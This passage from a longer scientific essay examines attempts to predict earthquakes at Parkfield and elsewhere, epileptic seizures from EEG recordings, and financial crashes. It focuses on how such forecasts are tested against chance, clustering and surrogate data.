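The first level A alert began on 20 October 1992, after an earthquake of magnitude 4.7. The public warning expired 72 hours later without a larger earthquake. Roeloffs and Langbein also count four alerts at the next level, 42 at the third and 109 at the fourth, none of which preceded the expected earthquake.

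After the 1992 alert, researchers noticed that the fault had gone through an unusual sequence of creep episodes at the start of that month, directly above where the magnitude 4.7 earthquake then struck. This apparent precursor was unreliable, because earthquakes directly below the creeping section had followed only one of eight similar sequences since 1988.

Other apparent precursors also failed. The water level in one well dropped by up to 20 cm several times a year, a change that researchers elsewhere had taken for a sign of an approaching earthquake. Two groups reported that small earthquakes had become rarer since 1986, and one concluded that the expected large earthquake would come by March 1992. The apparent decrease came from changes in how the Geological Survey calculated magnitudes.

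### 28 September 2004

The earthquake came almost 12 years after the window closed. It had a magnitude of 6.0 and broke the expected stretch of fault, but it started near the opposite end from the 1966 earthquake and ran in the opposite direction. Harris and Arrowsmith (2006), in *Introduction to the Special Issue on the 2004 Parkfield Earthquake*, report that the instruments seem to have recorded nothing statistically significant beforehand. There was also no magnitude 5 foreshock.

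Two weeks after the earthquake, the Los Angeles Times' *Subtle Signs May Have Hinted at Earthquake* (2004) reported slow movements of the ground and deep water in the 24 hours before it. The full analysis did not support this. Johnston and colleagues (2006), in *Continuous borehole strain and pore pressure in the near field*, found no coherent acceleration in the weeks to seconds before the rupture. A few sites showed small changes during the last day, but these were not significant and did not have the shape expected from slow slip. Borcherdt and colleagues (2006), in *Recordings of the 2004 Parkfield earthquake on the General Earthquake Observation System*, found no precursory strain 25 seconds before the earthquake, at a sensitivity of one part in a hundred billion and distances of 0.5 to 12 km from the rupture.

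This is strong evidence because some models had predicted a detectable signal. In one simulation from 1992, slip near the earthquake's starting point accelerated and deformed the surface by 5 to 40 parts per billion in the last several days before the earthquake, which the strainmeters could have detected. They might still have missed a smaller slip. The magnitude 4.7 earthquake of 1992 deformed the ground at the nearest strainmeters by at most 20 parts per billion, and if the same slip had taken two or three days, the noise would have hidden it.

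The 2004 records limit how large any such preparation could have been. According to Harris and Arrowsmith, the rupture probably started in a zone less than 30 m across, which released less seismic moment (fault area times slip times rock stiffness) than a magnitude 2.2 earthquake. The whole earthquake released at least 500,000 times as much. Earthquakes as small as magnitude 2.2 are common near Parkfield, and their records alone would not show which one is about to grow.

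Shelly (2009), in *Possible deep fault slip preceding the 2004 Parkfield earthquake*, found no obvious short-term precursor, but reported a possible earlier sign in the more frequent, migrating tremor deep below the fault during the preceding three months. This is a retrospective finding from one earthquake. Bursts of creep along the fault, a different kind of activity, illustrate how false positives could arise. Discover's *Starts and Stops* describes strong bursts in the area in mid-2006 and again in late 2008 and early 2009, with no large earthquake after either.

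After the earthquake, Schorlemmer and Wiemer (2005) argued in *Microseismicity data forecast rupture area* that the sizes of small earthquakes over the preceding decades would have allowed an accurate forecast of which part of the fault would break. They suggested applying the method to other well-monitored faults. A map of where a fault will break is useful to builders, but it does not show when the fault will break.

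The 2004 earthquake matched the forecast in size and location, but there was a dispute over whether this partly vindicated the forecast. In *The 2004 Parkfield Earthquake, the 1985 Prediction, and Characteristic Earthquakes*, Jackson and Kagan argue that it did not. They call the prediction too vague and argue that an earthquake matching its general description could quite probably have occurred by chance. They also suggest that the choice of which magnitudes to include made the Parkfield sequence look more regular than it was.

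The experiment still made the 2004 earthquake the best-recorded in the world at the time, and researchers could follow the fault's slip in detail from seconds to months. They found that the fault released about as much moment by slow slip afterwards as in the earthquake itself. One station recorded an acceleration of more than twice gravity, among the highest ever measured, which matters for building design. Emergency planners in southern California and at the Long Valley volcanic area also copied the experiment's system of alert levels.

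### Haicheng and Tangshan

The hopes for Parkfield owed much to a successful warning in China. In February 1975, Chinese authorities warned the city of Haicheng, and many people had left their homes before a magnitude 7.3 earthquake struck. Hundreds of foreshocks had shaken the area in the preceding days, and these probably did more to prompt the evacuations than any of the subtler signs that observers reported. Roeloffs and Langbein write that prediction seemed close to a breakthrough at the time, but that the early successes have not been repeated.

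In July 1976 an earthquake destroyed another Chinese city, Tangshan, and killed more than 200,000 people. It had no comparable foreshocks, and residents received no warning.

According to Roeloffs and Langbein, foreshocks precede about 35% of southern California's earthquakes of magnitude 5 or more. Parkfield's record is similar, with magnitude 5 foreshocks known before only two of its six earthquakes since 1881. Even a rule that caught every foreshock would therefore miss most earthquakes. It would also raise many false alarms, because nobody can tell a foreshock from any other small earthquake until the larger one happens.

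### The VAN method and the random alarm

Since the 1980s, the Greek physicists Varotsos, Alexopoulos and Nomikos have claimed to predict earthquakes from changes in natural electric currents in the ground, a method called VAN after their initials. The instruments at Parkfield recorded no such changes before the 2004 earthquake, but the longer dispute was over how to count the method's successes in Greece.

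An alarm can often succeed by chance if earthquakes are frequent and its limits on time, place and magnitude are wide. Suppose a region has ten earthquakes a year of the relevant size, and each alarm lasts three weeks. If the earthquakes are independent of one another, an alarm issued at random has a 1 − exp(−10 × 21/365), or 44%, chance of including at least one. Accepting near misses in magnitude or location afterwards raises the success rate further. The limits therefore have to be fixed before the earthquake, and the alarms have to be compared with random ones of the same length, area and magnitude range.

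Even comparison with a random alarm is too easy a test, because earthquakes cluster. Suppose 100 earthquakes occur in ten years, 40 of them within ten days of an earlier one. A rule that switches on an alarm for ten days after every earthquake catches 40% of the earthquakes, yet the alarm is active for at most 1,000 of 3,650 days, or 27% of the time. The rule beats a random alarm without using any precursor, so a fairer test compares the prediction method with this rule.

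In *Evaluating the statistical validity beyond chance of 'VAN' earthquake predictions* (1992), Mulargia and Gasperini attributed the VAN method's apparent success to chance. They found that its predictions were linked more closely to earlier earthquakes than to later ones. Defenders of VAN disputed the limits the critics had set for counting a prediction as a success, a disagreement that is hard to settle when the original predictions leave room for interpretation.

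### Whether prediction is possible at all

In *Earthquakes Cannot Be Predicted* (1997), Geller, Jackson and colleagues gave a physical reason for the failures. Any small earthquake has some chance of growing into a large one. Whether it does depends on fine details of stress and strength throughout a large volume of rock, and nobody can measure these. The tiny starting zone of the 2004 earthquake is consistent with this view.

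Other seismologists considered the conclusion too general. Some argue that large earthquakes, unlike small ones, recur at fairly regular intervals because a fault needs time to rebuild its stress. On this view, the useful question is how predictable earthquakes are at a given scale of time and space. Harris and Arrowsmith accept that the timing of earthquakes at Parkfield may not be random, although the simple models of recurrence failed there. But the argument about intervals concerns forecasts over decades, and a fault could have a fairly regular cycle and still give no warning in the hours before it ruptures.

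### A two-hour signal in GPS data

Bletery and Nocquet (2023), in *The precursory phase of large earthquakes*, looked for such a sign by combining 3,026 GPS records from the 24 hours before 90 earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more. For each station, they calculated the direction in which slow slip at the earthquake's starting point would push the ground, and measured the movement in that direction. The sum of these movements across all records rose at an accelerating rate during about the last two hours. The signal is far too weak to see before any single earthquake, so even if it is real, it could not provide a warning with present instruments.

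Kyle Bradley and Judith Hubbard soon objected that the rise could come from noise shared by neighbouring stations, for instance from errors in satellite positions. They reported that the rise disappeared when they removed this noise.

Averaging explains why shared noise matters so much. If n stations have independent noise of variance v, their average has variance v/n. If a fraction r of the variance is common to all of them, the average has variance

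v × (r + (1 − r)/n)

The first term does not shrink as stations are added. The GPS study had about 34 stations per earthquake, so with r = 0.3 the noise in the average for one earthquake is about 3.3 times what independent noise would give, and a rise that looks exceptional may be ordinary. Shared noise partly cancels if slip would push the stations in different directions, but it adds up if they all lie on the same side of the earthquake, as they often do along a coast. But a filter that removes whatever neighbouring stations have in common can also remove part of a real signal, because real slip also moves neighbouring stations together. The disappearance of the rise after filtering therefore leaves the claim unproven but does not show that slow slip was absent.

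### What forecasts of clusters can do

The clustering of earthquakes undermines naive tests of predictions, but it is also the basis of the short-term forecasts that work. After a large earthquake, the rate of aftershocks falls roughly as 1/t, where t is the time since the earthquake, so about as many aftershocks occur between day 10 and day 100 as between day 1 and day 10.

Earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each one-unit increase in magnitude. The largest aftershock is typically about 1.2 units smaller than the main earthquake, so a sequence has on average roughly one aftershock above that level. The expected number that match or exceed the main earthquake is then 10^(−1.2), or about 0.06. A given earthquake therefore has about a 6% chance of being the foreshock of one as large or larger, with most of the risk in the first days. Statistical models refine this estimate by including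 the aftershocks that aftershocks themselves trigger.

Emergency services can use a forecast of this kind to estimate how many aftershocks to expect in the coming week and how likely a damaging one is. The forecast cannot identify which small earthquake will grow into a large one, and it gives no special warning of a large earthquake that has no foreshocks, such as the one at Tangshan.

Seismologists can test earthquake forecasts prospectively by having forecasters file an expected number of earthquakes, λ, for each cell of a map before the test period begins. If n earthquakes occur in a cell, a standard score is n ln λ − λ, summed over all cells. Suppose a new model expects 0.5 earthquakes in a cell and a reference model expects 0.1. The new model scores 1.21 more than the reference if one earthquake occurs and 0.4 less if none does. A model that raises its numbers everywhere is therefore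 penalised in every cell without an earthquake, and these cells usually far outnumber the rest.

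## Continuous recordings and a clinical trial: epileptic seizures

Researchers can test a seizure warning method many times on the same person, because a patient with severe epilepsy can have several seizures a month and electrodes can record the brain continuously between them. By comparison, seismologists at Parkfield waited 38 years between two earthquakes.

During a seizure, large groups of nerve cells fire in abnormal synchrony. The change is easy to see in an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's voltages. When drugs fail, surgeons may place electrodes inside the skull for several days to find the region where the seizures start. Most research on seizure prediction uses such recordings. Seizures take up less than 0.1% of a typical patient's life, according to *Seizure prediction* (2016), a commentary in the journal *Brain*, but their apparent unpredictability is itself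 a heavy burden.

### The claims of the late 1990s

For almost 40 years, neuroscientists thought that seizures began abruptly, a few seconds before symptoms. The review *Prediction of epileptic seizures* (2002) described growing evidence that seizures develop over minutes to hours, and anticipated implantable warning devices.

Much of that evidence came from methods for studying chaotic systems. The analyst treats each run of several successive values in the recording as the coordinates of one point, so the whole recording becomes a cloud of points. Correlation density is the share of pairs of points that lie within a fixed distance of each other. Correlation dimension measures how fast that share grows with the distance. If doubling the distance quadruples the share, the dimension is 2. A drop in the dimension suggests that the activity has become simpler.

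In 1998, Martinerie and colleagues reported that changes in correlation density preceded 89% of 19 seizures in 11 patients, by an average of 2.6 minutes. That year, Lehnertz and Elger reported that drops in a version of the correlation dimension preceded 94% of 16 seizures in 16 patients, by an average of 11.5 minutes and with no false alarms.

These figures rested on limited data. *Comparison of three nonlinear seizure prediction methods* (Maiwald, Winterhalder and colleagues, 2004) lists 14 studies published between 1998 and 2003. In seven of them, including the one by Martinerie and colleagues, the researchers analysed only recordings that ended in a seizure, so they could not know how often the same change occurred when no seizure was near. The same kind of selection misled researchers who studied only collapsed ecosystems. Lehnertz and Elger did have recordings from periods far from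 a seizure, but they had only one seizure per patient, so they could not check whether the method worked twice on the same person.

Kreuz, Andrzejak and colleagues (2004), in *Measure profile surrogates*, suggest that many claims might also come from choosing the best parameter, measure, electrode or patient after seeing the results. Even when a change is real, a supposedly nonlinear sign of a seizure can simply be a rise in variance. If the voltage swings double in size, all the distances between points double too, so fewer pairs lie within the fixed distance and the correlation density falls.

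### Retests on longer recordings

Problems first appeared when researchers applied the same methods to more data. In 2001, Lehnertz and colleagues applied their method to 95 seizures in 59 patients and detected 47% of them, still with no false alarms. In 2002, De Clercq and colleagues tested two of the published measures on 12 seizures recorded from the scalp and predicted none. A year earlier, another group had reported predicting 96% of seizures with one of those measures, also using scalp recordings.

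Maiwald and colleagues then compared three methods on the same data from 21 patients, which included 88 seizures and 509 hours of recordings at least one hour away from any seizure. They counted a prediction as correct if a minimum time passed after the alarm without a seizure, so that the patient could act, and a seizure then came within a fixed window. The minimum can be a few seconds for electrical stimulation, tens of seconds if the patient only needs to get off a staircase, and longer for a drug that has to reach the brain. The researchers set each method's alarm threshold to produce a chosen rate of false alarms and counted the seizures it predicted.

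With 1 to 3.6 false alarms a day, the method of Lehnertz and Elger predicted 13% to 30% of seizures, and a method based on the energy of the signal predicted 18% to 31%. The similarity index predicted 21% to 42%, compared with 83% to 96% in earlier studies.

As with earthquakes, random alarms would have caught some of these seizures. If they come at a rate F and each covers a window of length W, the share they catch is

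1 − exp(−F·W)

With one false alarm an hour and a 50-minute window, random alarms would predict 57% of seizures by chance, and alarms at regular hourly intervals would predict 83%. With 3.6 false alarms a day and a 30-minute window, random alarms would predict only about 7%, so the similarity index probably did contain some information, but not enough to be useful. Patients with drug-resistant epilepsy have about three seizures a month in ordinary life. At 3.6 false alarms a day, such a patient would get 108 false alarms a month, and 97% of all alarms would be false even if the method predicted every seizure.

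Predicting seizures in this data set was also easier than in real life, because it contained only the 50 minutes before each seizure and about one day of seizure-free recording per patient. Andrzejak, Chicharro and colleagues (2009), in *Seizure prediction*, cite eight such retests from 2003 to 2005, including those by Aschenbrenner-Scheibe, Lai, Mormann and their colleagues. They conclude that the methods performed far too poorly for clinical use and that the promising early results had not held up.

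### Seizure-time surrogates

The formula for a random alarm assumes that alarms come at a constant rate, but EEG measures drift over the day and change for some time after a seizure. In *Put your seizure prediction statistics to the test*, Andrzejak, Kreuz and colleagues (2003) proposed a test that keeps the recording unchanged and moves the seizure times. The moved times are a form of surrogate data, like the artificial series that ecologists compare with their records.

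Suppose a patient has seizures 20, 26, 60 and 95 hours into a recording. The analyst first scores the method on these real times, for example by how well it separates the hours before seizures from all other hours. The intervals between seizures, with the first measured from the start of the recording, are 20, 6, 34 and 35 hours. Shuffling them into the order 34, 20, 35 and 6 puts the artificial seizures at 34, 54, 89 and 95 hours. The analyst scores the method on the same recording using these times, then does the same for 18 other shuffles. If the method has no connection with seizures, the real times are one of 20 equivalent sets and have a 1 in 20 chance of getting the highest score. A real score above all 19 others is therefore significant at the 5% level.

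Keeping the intervals preserves the number of seizures and their tendency to come close together. As with other surrogates, the analyst has to repeat any search for the best electrode or setting on every shuffle. When Andrzejak and colleagues applied the test to recordings from patients with temporal lobe epilepsy, their method scored rather high on the real seizure times, but it scored just as high on many of the shuffled ones. Without the shuffles, the result would have looked like evidence of a detectable state before seizures.

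The test needs enough seizures, because three intervals can be put in only six different orders, and gaps in a recording rule out some of those. Shuffling also changes the time of day at which seizures occur. If a patient's seizures and the EEG measure both follow a daily rhythm, the real times can score higher than the shuffled ones even if nothing special happens in the brain before a seizure. Testing many electrodes can also produce false positives. *Evaluation of selected recurrence measures in discriminating pre-ictal and inter-ictal periods* (2016) involved 1,370 significance tests and had to correct for that number, because about 70 would come out positive by chance at the 5% level.

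In 2009, Andrzejak and colleagues proposed shuffling the alarms instead of the seizures, which lets analysts preserve other features of a method, such as a change in its alarm rate after each seizure. They also warned that some methods may appear to beat chance only because researchers used the wrong model of chance.

A 2007 review by Mormann and colleagues turned these lessons into guidelines. It recommended that researchers test prediction methods on continuous, unselected recordings lasting several days, and report both sensitivity (the share of seizures predicted) and the time patients spend under false warnings. They should also show by simulation that a method beats chance, and test it on data they did not use to tune it. The review found too little evidence to conclude that seizures could be predicted.

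### The implanted advisory device

*Prediction of seizure likelihood with a long-term, implanted seizure advisory system* (Cook, O'Brien and colleagues, 2013) reports the first trial to give patients seizure warnings in daily life. The researchers, working in Australia, implanted a device with 16 electrodes on the surface of the brain in each of 15 adults who had 2 to 12 disabling seizures a month. They first recorded each patient's EEG and used it to set up an algorithm that classified the patient's seizure risk over time as low, moderate or high.

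The patients saw the advisories only if the algorithm passed a test fixed in advance. According to The Hospitalist, it had to beat a chance predictor that gave warnings for the same amount of time, and its sensitivity could not be statistically inferior to 65%. The algorithm passed for eleven patients, who entered the advisory phase, in which a red signal meant high risk and a blue one low risk. The system met its performance criteria in eight of the eleven. In two patients, every seizure came during a red signal, with a mean warning time of 114 minutes.

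*Critical slowing down as a biomarker for seizure susceptibility* (Maturana, Meisel and colleagues, 2020), a later study of the same recordings, reports averages for the trial. While the researchers were setting up the algorithms, 72% of seizures fell in high-risk periods, which took up 31% of the time. In the advisory phase, these figures were 58% and 25%. Both fell by almost the same proportion, so in each phase the device caught about 2.3 times as many seizures as a random alarm of the same length would have. Maturana and colleagues nevertheless describe the change as a drop in performance. Sensitivity did vary more between patients in the advisory phase, with its standard deviation rising from 13 to 25 percentage points.

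The blue signal had a negative predictive value of 98% to 100% in the five patients who had it, meaning that a seizure almost never followed. But someone with three seizures a month has no seizure in 99.6% of hours and about 90% of days, so the figure is impressive only if the blue signals lasted many hours.

Eleven device-related adverse events occurred in the first four months, two of them serious. Cook and colleagues found no significant change in measures of clinical benefit over that period. The trial was small and designed mainly to test safety, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit. It showed that warnings issued before the outcome was known could beat chance in some patients, which researchers had failed to show convincingly for decades.

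### Seizure cycles

Recordings that lasted months also showed that, in many patients, seizures and the small abnormal discharges between them, called epileptiform spikes, follow rhythms of about a day and of several days to weeks. A hospital stay of a few days could not reveal this. Baud, Proix and colleagues, in *Seizure forecasting*, credit the discovery to the trials of long-term EEG devices.

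If a patient's seizures follow a cycle, a forecaster can estimate the risk at each point in the cycle without predicting the moment of any particular seizure. Suppose a patient has 100 seizures in 500 days and a ten-day cycle, and 70 of the seizures fall in the same quarter of the cycle. That quarter covers 125 days, so the patient averages 0.56 seizures a day during it and 0.08 a day the rest of the time, a sevenfold difference. The patient could plan to swim or drive on the low-risk days.

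Maturana and colleagues built a forecast of this kind from the trial's recordings, which covered 2,871 seizures in 14 patients over an average of about 17 months each. They excluded the fifteenth patient because almost 80% of the data were missing. Every two minutes, they took one second of EEG and calculated its variance, the width of its autocorrelation function (how long the signal keeps resembling itself) and its spike rate. They split each series into a slow rhythm of more than two days and a fast one of a day or less, divided each rhythm's cycle into 20 phases, and counted how often a seizure occurred in each phase. They then multiplied the resulting probabilities to get an overall risk, which they classed as low, medium or high.

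They did this with cycles learned from the whole recording, which shows the best possible performance. They also did it using only past data at every step, as a real device would have to, starting after a patient's tenth seizure.

| Forecast | Seizures in high-risk periods | Time in high-risk periods | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory device, set-up phase | 72% | 31% | 2.3 |
| Advisory device, advisory phase | 58% | 25% | 2.3 |
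| Cycles, learned from all data | 84% | 8% | 10.5 |
| Cycles, learned from past data only | 77% | 9% | 8.6 |

The forecasts from past data also did better than earlier algorithms on the same recordings for all but two patients. The comparison with the device is less direct than it looks in the table. The trial used only part of the data, the studies defined time in high risk differently, and the cycle method sets the risk level only two to four minutes before a seizure. The researchers also developed the method on these recordings, so the second version only simulates a prospective test.

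The chance predictor in this study moved at random between the three risk levels. A rule that declares high risk after every seizure would be a harder comparison, because nine of the 14 patients had seizures in clusters. Aftershocks similarly made it easier for earthquake predictions to beat chance. Variance and autocorrelation did significantly improve on spike rates alone, but the researchers attribute most of the gain over earlier algorithms to the longer rhythms.

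### Evidence for and against slowing down

Maturana and colleagues concluded that the brain slows down before seizures, as theory predicts for a system approaching a bifurcation. A year earlier, Wilkat, Rings and Lehnertz (2019) had reached the opposite conclusion in *No evidence for critical slowing down prior to human epileptic seizures*. Lehnertz had also co-written one of the optimistic 1998 papers.

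Wilkat and colleagues analysed 2,056 hours of recordings from 28 patients, with 105 seizures and 1,647 electrode sites. They calculated variance and lag-1 autocorrelation in windows of about 20 seconds, and used the AUC to compare the values in the last four hours before a seizure with those in the rest of the recording. They repeated this for the last two hours, one hour and half hour, and tested every site against 19 sets of shuffled seizure times.

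About one site in seven passed the test for autocorrelation, and slightly fewer passed for variance. Chance would give only 5% if the sites were independent, but neighbouring electrodes record similar activity, so a chance result in one patient can add dozens of sites. At most of the sites that passed, both indicators were lower before seizures than at other times, whereas slowing down would raise them. Restricting the search to the regions where the seizures started did not help. After further checks, signs of slowing down remained in only two or three patients, at 1% to 2% of their sites.

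The test itself has a small problem. Wilkat and colleagues report 19 different shuffles for each patient, but with 105 seizures among 28 patients, at least three patients had three seizures or fewer, which allows at most five new orders. They do not explain how they handled this. It affects a few patients at most and would not turn a negative result into a positive one.

The evidence that seizures are critical transitions is weaker than the abstract of the 2020 paper implies. On the scale of minutes, Maturana and colleagues report signs of a critical transition in 13 of 14 patients. Three of the 13 showed little slowing down, only a sharp drop in autocorrelation as the seizure began, which the researchers describe as the pattern for a seizure set off by a sudden disturbance. For the others, they compared the peak autocorrelation around the seizure with its level five minutes before. The highest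 point of any fluctuating series lies above its usual level, so a fairer comparison would use peaks picked the same way at random times.

Over longer periods, the two indicators rose gradually before the first seizure of a cluster in nine of the 14 patients. But in four patients, most seizures came while the indicators were falling. The forecast also works for these four because it learns which phase is dangerous for each patient, whether the indicators are rising or falling. Its success is therefore good evidence for cycles but little evidence about whether a bifurcation causes the seizures. Maturana and colleagues suggest that in these four patients the daily rhythm may control whether the brain has one stable state or two. That is possible, but a theory that allows the indicators to either rise or fall before seizures is hard to test with them.

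### Why the two studies disagree

Maturana and colleagues attribute the conflict to time scale, writing that their warning signals change over hours and days while earlier studies looked at seconds to minutes. This does not fit the study by Wilkat and colleagues, who looked up to four hours ahead. Total recording length is a better explanation. Wilkat and colleagues had on average about three days of recordings and four seizures per patient, while the slow cycles in Maturana and colleagues' study lasted 10.5 days on average and the forecasts began only after ten seizures.

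The two groups also asked different questions. Wilkat and colleagues asked whether the indicators are higher before a seizure, while Maturana and colleagues asked at what point in the cycle seizures occur. Suppose autocorrelation rises and falls smoothly every 24 hours, and every seizure comes exactly halfway up the rise. The phase then predicts the seizures perfectly, but the indicator is only at its average level when a seizure starts and is below average in the four hours before. The AUC for those four hours is 0.33, which would suggest the opposite of slowing down. With a ten-day cycle, the AUC is 0.48, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

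This could account for some of the sites where the indicators were lower before seizures, but it is not a complete explanation. Wilkat and colleagues also tested how fast the indicators were changing, which should reveal a rising phase, and got much the same result. However, a rate of change calculated from short windows may be too noisy to show a slow rise.

Both groups found strong daily rhythms in the indicators. Wilkat and colleagues say the sleep-wake cycle may be a confounder, and Maturana and colleagues acknowledge that a daily cycle would exist even without epilepsy. Conditions in hospital also differ from those at home. Doctors often reduce patients' drugs during monitoring to provoke seizures, and signals from newly implanted electrodes are unstable for weeks.

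Neither study settles whether a seizure is a critical transition in the strict sense. Wilkat and colleagues point out that seizures could also be noise-induced or rate-induced transitions. There may also be more than one kind of seizure. Andrzejak and colleagues considered an abrupt start more plausible in epilepsies that involve the whole brain from the beginning, and a gradual start more plausible in epilepsies that begin in one region. Both studies examined epilepsies that begin in one region.

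### Disturbing the brain on purpose

A more direct test is to disturb the brain and time its recovery, much as Lohmann used volcanic eruptions to time the recovery of the ice-age climate. The experimenter can choose the size and timing of a small electrical pulse, unlike those of an eruption. *Active probing to highlight approaching transitions to ictal states* (2021) tried this in a computer model of connected brain regions. The responses to the pulses became more variable and more strongly autocorrelated as the model approached a seizure. Experiments on slices of brain tissue had given similar results, but the researchers said it was a matter of debate whether human seizures begin with a critical transition.

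Progress towards a clinical device has been slower than progress on algorithms. *Seizure prediction*, a 2018 review, reported successful prospective prediction in only a small number of patients. According to Neuroscience News's account of the 2019 study, *Epilepsy*, systems using other precursors worked for about half of patients and were prone to false alarms. Lehnertz complains in *Seizure prediction* that public data sets and competitions have led researchers to apply many techniques blindly until one gives a significant result, the same habit that inflated the claims of the 1990s.

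In 2025, *On brain stimulation in epilepsy* still described using stimulation to measure the state of the brain as underexplored in the clinic. A trial of this use would have to follow patients at home for months, because recovery times measured at midnight and at noon may differ for reasons unrelated to the next seizure.

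## Market data and dated forecasts: financial crashes

Daily stock price records go back more than a century and include several crashes, so an analyst can test a warning signal on those crashes and count its false alarms in quiet decades. In 2009, Scheffer and colleagues listed financial markets among the systems in which critical slowing down might precede a collapse. Investors who hear a forecast can act on it and change the outcome, a problem that mostly does not arise with earthquakes and seizures.

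### Rising variance without slower recovery

In *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical Transitions* (2016), Guttal, Raghavendra and colleagues applied the standard procedure to the crashes of 1929, 1987, 2000 and 2008. For each crash, they took the 1,000 trading days before the last peak of the Dow Jones index of US shares, removed the trend and calculated the indicators in 500-day windows. Stopping at the peak excluded the fall itself. Before all four crashes, variance rose strongly, but autocorrelation showed a weak trend or none. The pattern was similar in two other US indices and in the German and British markets.

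Guttal and colleagues conclude that the crashes were chance transitions caused by shocks that grew stronger, which would raise variance but not autocorrelation. They illustrate this with a system that has two stable states:

dx = (−h + 3x − x³) dt + s dW

The upper state disappears in a fold at h = 2. In this test, h stayed at 0, far from the fold, while s slowly increased until the system jumped. Doubling s from 0.5 to 1 quadruples the variance and, by Kramers' formula, cuts the mean wait for a jump from about 100 million time units to about 130, but it doesn't change the recovery rate. A chance transition of this kind can therefore have a precursor trend, unlike one caused by shocks of constant strength.

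They then searched 115 years of Dow data for periods when Kendall's tau for variance exceeded 0.9, and found 16. Five came before the four major crashes, two of them before the 1929 crash. Four came before smaller crises in 1907, 1937, 1973 and 1983, and the other seven had no crisis nearby. The warnings came about three months to five years ahead.

The 16 periods add up to about 22 years, or 19% of the record. Six of the eight crises began during one of them, and the 1929 crash came ten days after another had ended. Alarms placed at random and covering the same total time would catch one or two of the eight, so the signal seems to contain information.

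The numbers of missed crashes and false alarms depend on which events qualify as crises. Guttal and colleagues report no missed crash, but their list leaves out the fall of 1961–1962, when the Dow lost more than a quarter of its value in about six months. Their nearest signal ended eight months before that fall began, and they count it as a false alarm. Yet they count a signal that ended in May 1927 as a success for the crash of October 1929, more than two years later. If a gap that long is acceptable, the 1961 signal was also a success, but if eight months is too long, the 1961–1962 fall was a missed transition.

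The rise in variance may also come partly from the boom itself. Guttal and colleagues appear to have measured fluctuations in index points. If an index doubles while its daily percentage changes stay the same size, its fluctuations in points double and their variance quadruples. The Dow more than doubled during the signal, from the end of 1995 to 2000. When they measured the variance of percentage returns instead, they found no consistent strong rise in the Dow or the S&P 500 before the 2000 crash.

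### Thirty-six tests on four crises

Diks, Hommes and Wang (2018), in *Critical slowing down as an early warning signal for financial crises?*, used the logarithm of prices, which avoids this problem. They examined Black Monday in 1987, the Asian crisis of 1997, the dot-com crash of 2000 and the 2008 crisis. For 2008 they used share prices, a measure of credit risk between banks, and an index of expected volatility. They calculated autocorrelation, standard deviation and mutual information (a measure of dependence that also captures nonlinear links) over the last 200 and 500 trading days before each crisis.

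Nearly every trend appeared significant under standard tests, but many of the trends were downward. Diks and colleagues therefore built 1,000 artificial price series by drawing daily returns at random from the real record, and counted how often these had an equally strong upward trend. Only two of the 36 tests were then significant at the 5% level, which is about what chance would produce. One came from the way the software grouped the data, and it disappeared when they corrected for this. The other was a rise in autocorrelation before Black Monday, with a tau of 0.78 over 200 days, but over 500 days autocorrelation fell, with a tau of −0.57.

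No rise in standard deviation passed the test either, although two came close. Diks and colleagues point out that this does not contradict the results of Guttal and colleagues, who studied partly different crises and used longer windows.

Markets may lack the stable state that the theory assumes. Diks and colleagues note that economists usually model the underlying value of shares as a random walk, in which a disturbance never fades because there is no fixed level to return to. The autocorrelation of prices is then always close to 1, and the recovery rate is always zero, so a loss of stability cannot show up as slower recovery.

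### Exchange rates every 15 seconds

Wen, Pica Ciamarra and Cheong (2018), in *How one might miss early warning signals of critical transitions*, suspected that negative results came from sampling too rarely. They used records of individual trades of the Australian dollar and the Swiss franc against the yen. They counted a signal only if autocorrelation, variance and the strength of slow fluctuations all rose significantly together and ended at high values. With prices every 15 or 30 seconds, they found signals for up to three days before the largest crash, on 6 October 2008. Most signals became unreliable when the interval between prices exceeded a few minutes.

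This is a plausible explanation for some missed transitions, but the signals at the shortest intervals are not an independent standard, because Wen and colleagues chose the settings that best matched large movements in the same data. They tested significance by shuffling the detrended prices, the kind of surrogate that Boettiger and Hastings warn against. Wen and colleagues describe this test as strict, but it is probably lenient.

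They also measured how often a signal was followed by a large movement, defined as one in the top 5% of movements over a tenth of a day. The chance was 1.7 times as high after a signal as without one in the weakest case, autocorrelation in the franc, and 11.9 times as high in the best case, variance in the Australian dollar from 2005 to 2010. But that variance signal beat the no-signal rate in only 66% of randomly chosen 250-day periods, the lowest share of any indicator, so much of its advantage probably came from a few turbulent months. As with earthquakes, a fairer comparison would be with a rule that raises an alarm after every large movement.

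Literature surveys can make the record look better than it is. Wen and colleagues list the 2015 draft of Diks and colleagues' study as positive for both autocorrelation and variance, although the published version found almost nothing. They list *Are critical slowing down indicators useful to detect financial crises?* (Gatfaoui, Nagot and de Peretti, 2016) as negative for autocorrelation and positive for variance, the pattern Guttal and colleagues found.

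### The log-periodic power law

Didier Sornette, a physicist at ETH Zurich, looks for warnings in the shape of the price curve instead of in the fluctuations around it. *Diagnosis and Prediction of Tipping Points in Financial Markets* (2010) defines a bubble as a period in which the growth rate of the price itself grows. A price that gains 1% every month grows exponentially. A price that gains 1%, then 2%, then 3% grows faster than that and cannot continue for long. Sornette's group describes such a price P with the log-periodic power law:

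ln P = A + B|t − tc|^α + C|t − tc|^α cos(ω ln|t − tc| + φ)

| Parameter | Meaning |
|---|---|
| tc | The most probable time at which the bubble ends |
| A | The logarithm of the price at tc |
| B | The size of the rise towards A (negative in a bubble) |
| α | How sharply the rise accelerates, typically about 0.33 |
| C | The size of the oscillations around the rise |
| ω | The frequency of the oscillations, typically about 6.4 |
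| φ | A shift that sets where in its cycle the oscillation is |

With α = 0.33, and ignoring the oscillations, the growth rate ten days before tc is almost five times the rate 100 days before. The oscillations also speed up. With ω = 6.4, the time left until tc shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 from one peak to the next, so peaks might come 270, 100, 37 and 14 days before tc.

The theory behind the formula is that traders imitate one another. As imitation grows stronger, so does the risk that they will all sell at once, and investors will hold the asset only if its price rises fast enough to compensate them for that risk. If a crash would cut the price by 20% and has a 1% chance of happening each day, the price has to rise by 0.2% a day, and it has to rise faster as a crash becomes more likely. The bubble can also end without a crash if growth levels off.

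The formula's seven free parameters make it easy to fit to past crashes. Once the analyst has chosen tc, α and ω, an ordinary linear regression gives the other four. The formula can therefore fit most records that rise faster and faster with a few waves. Random walks often have such waves, because each day's price starts from the previous day's. The analyst also chooses where the record starts and ends. For a forecast about Brazilian shares, Sornette's group fitted the formula to 212 stretches of one price record, of which 69 passed their filter.

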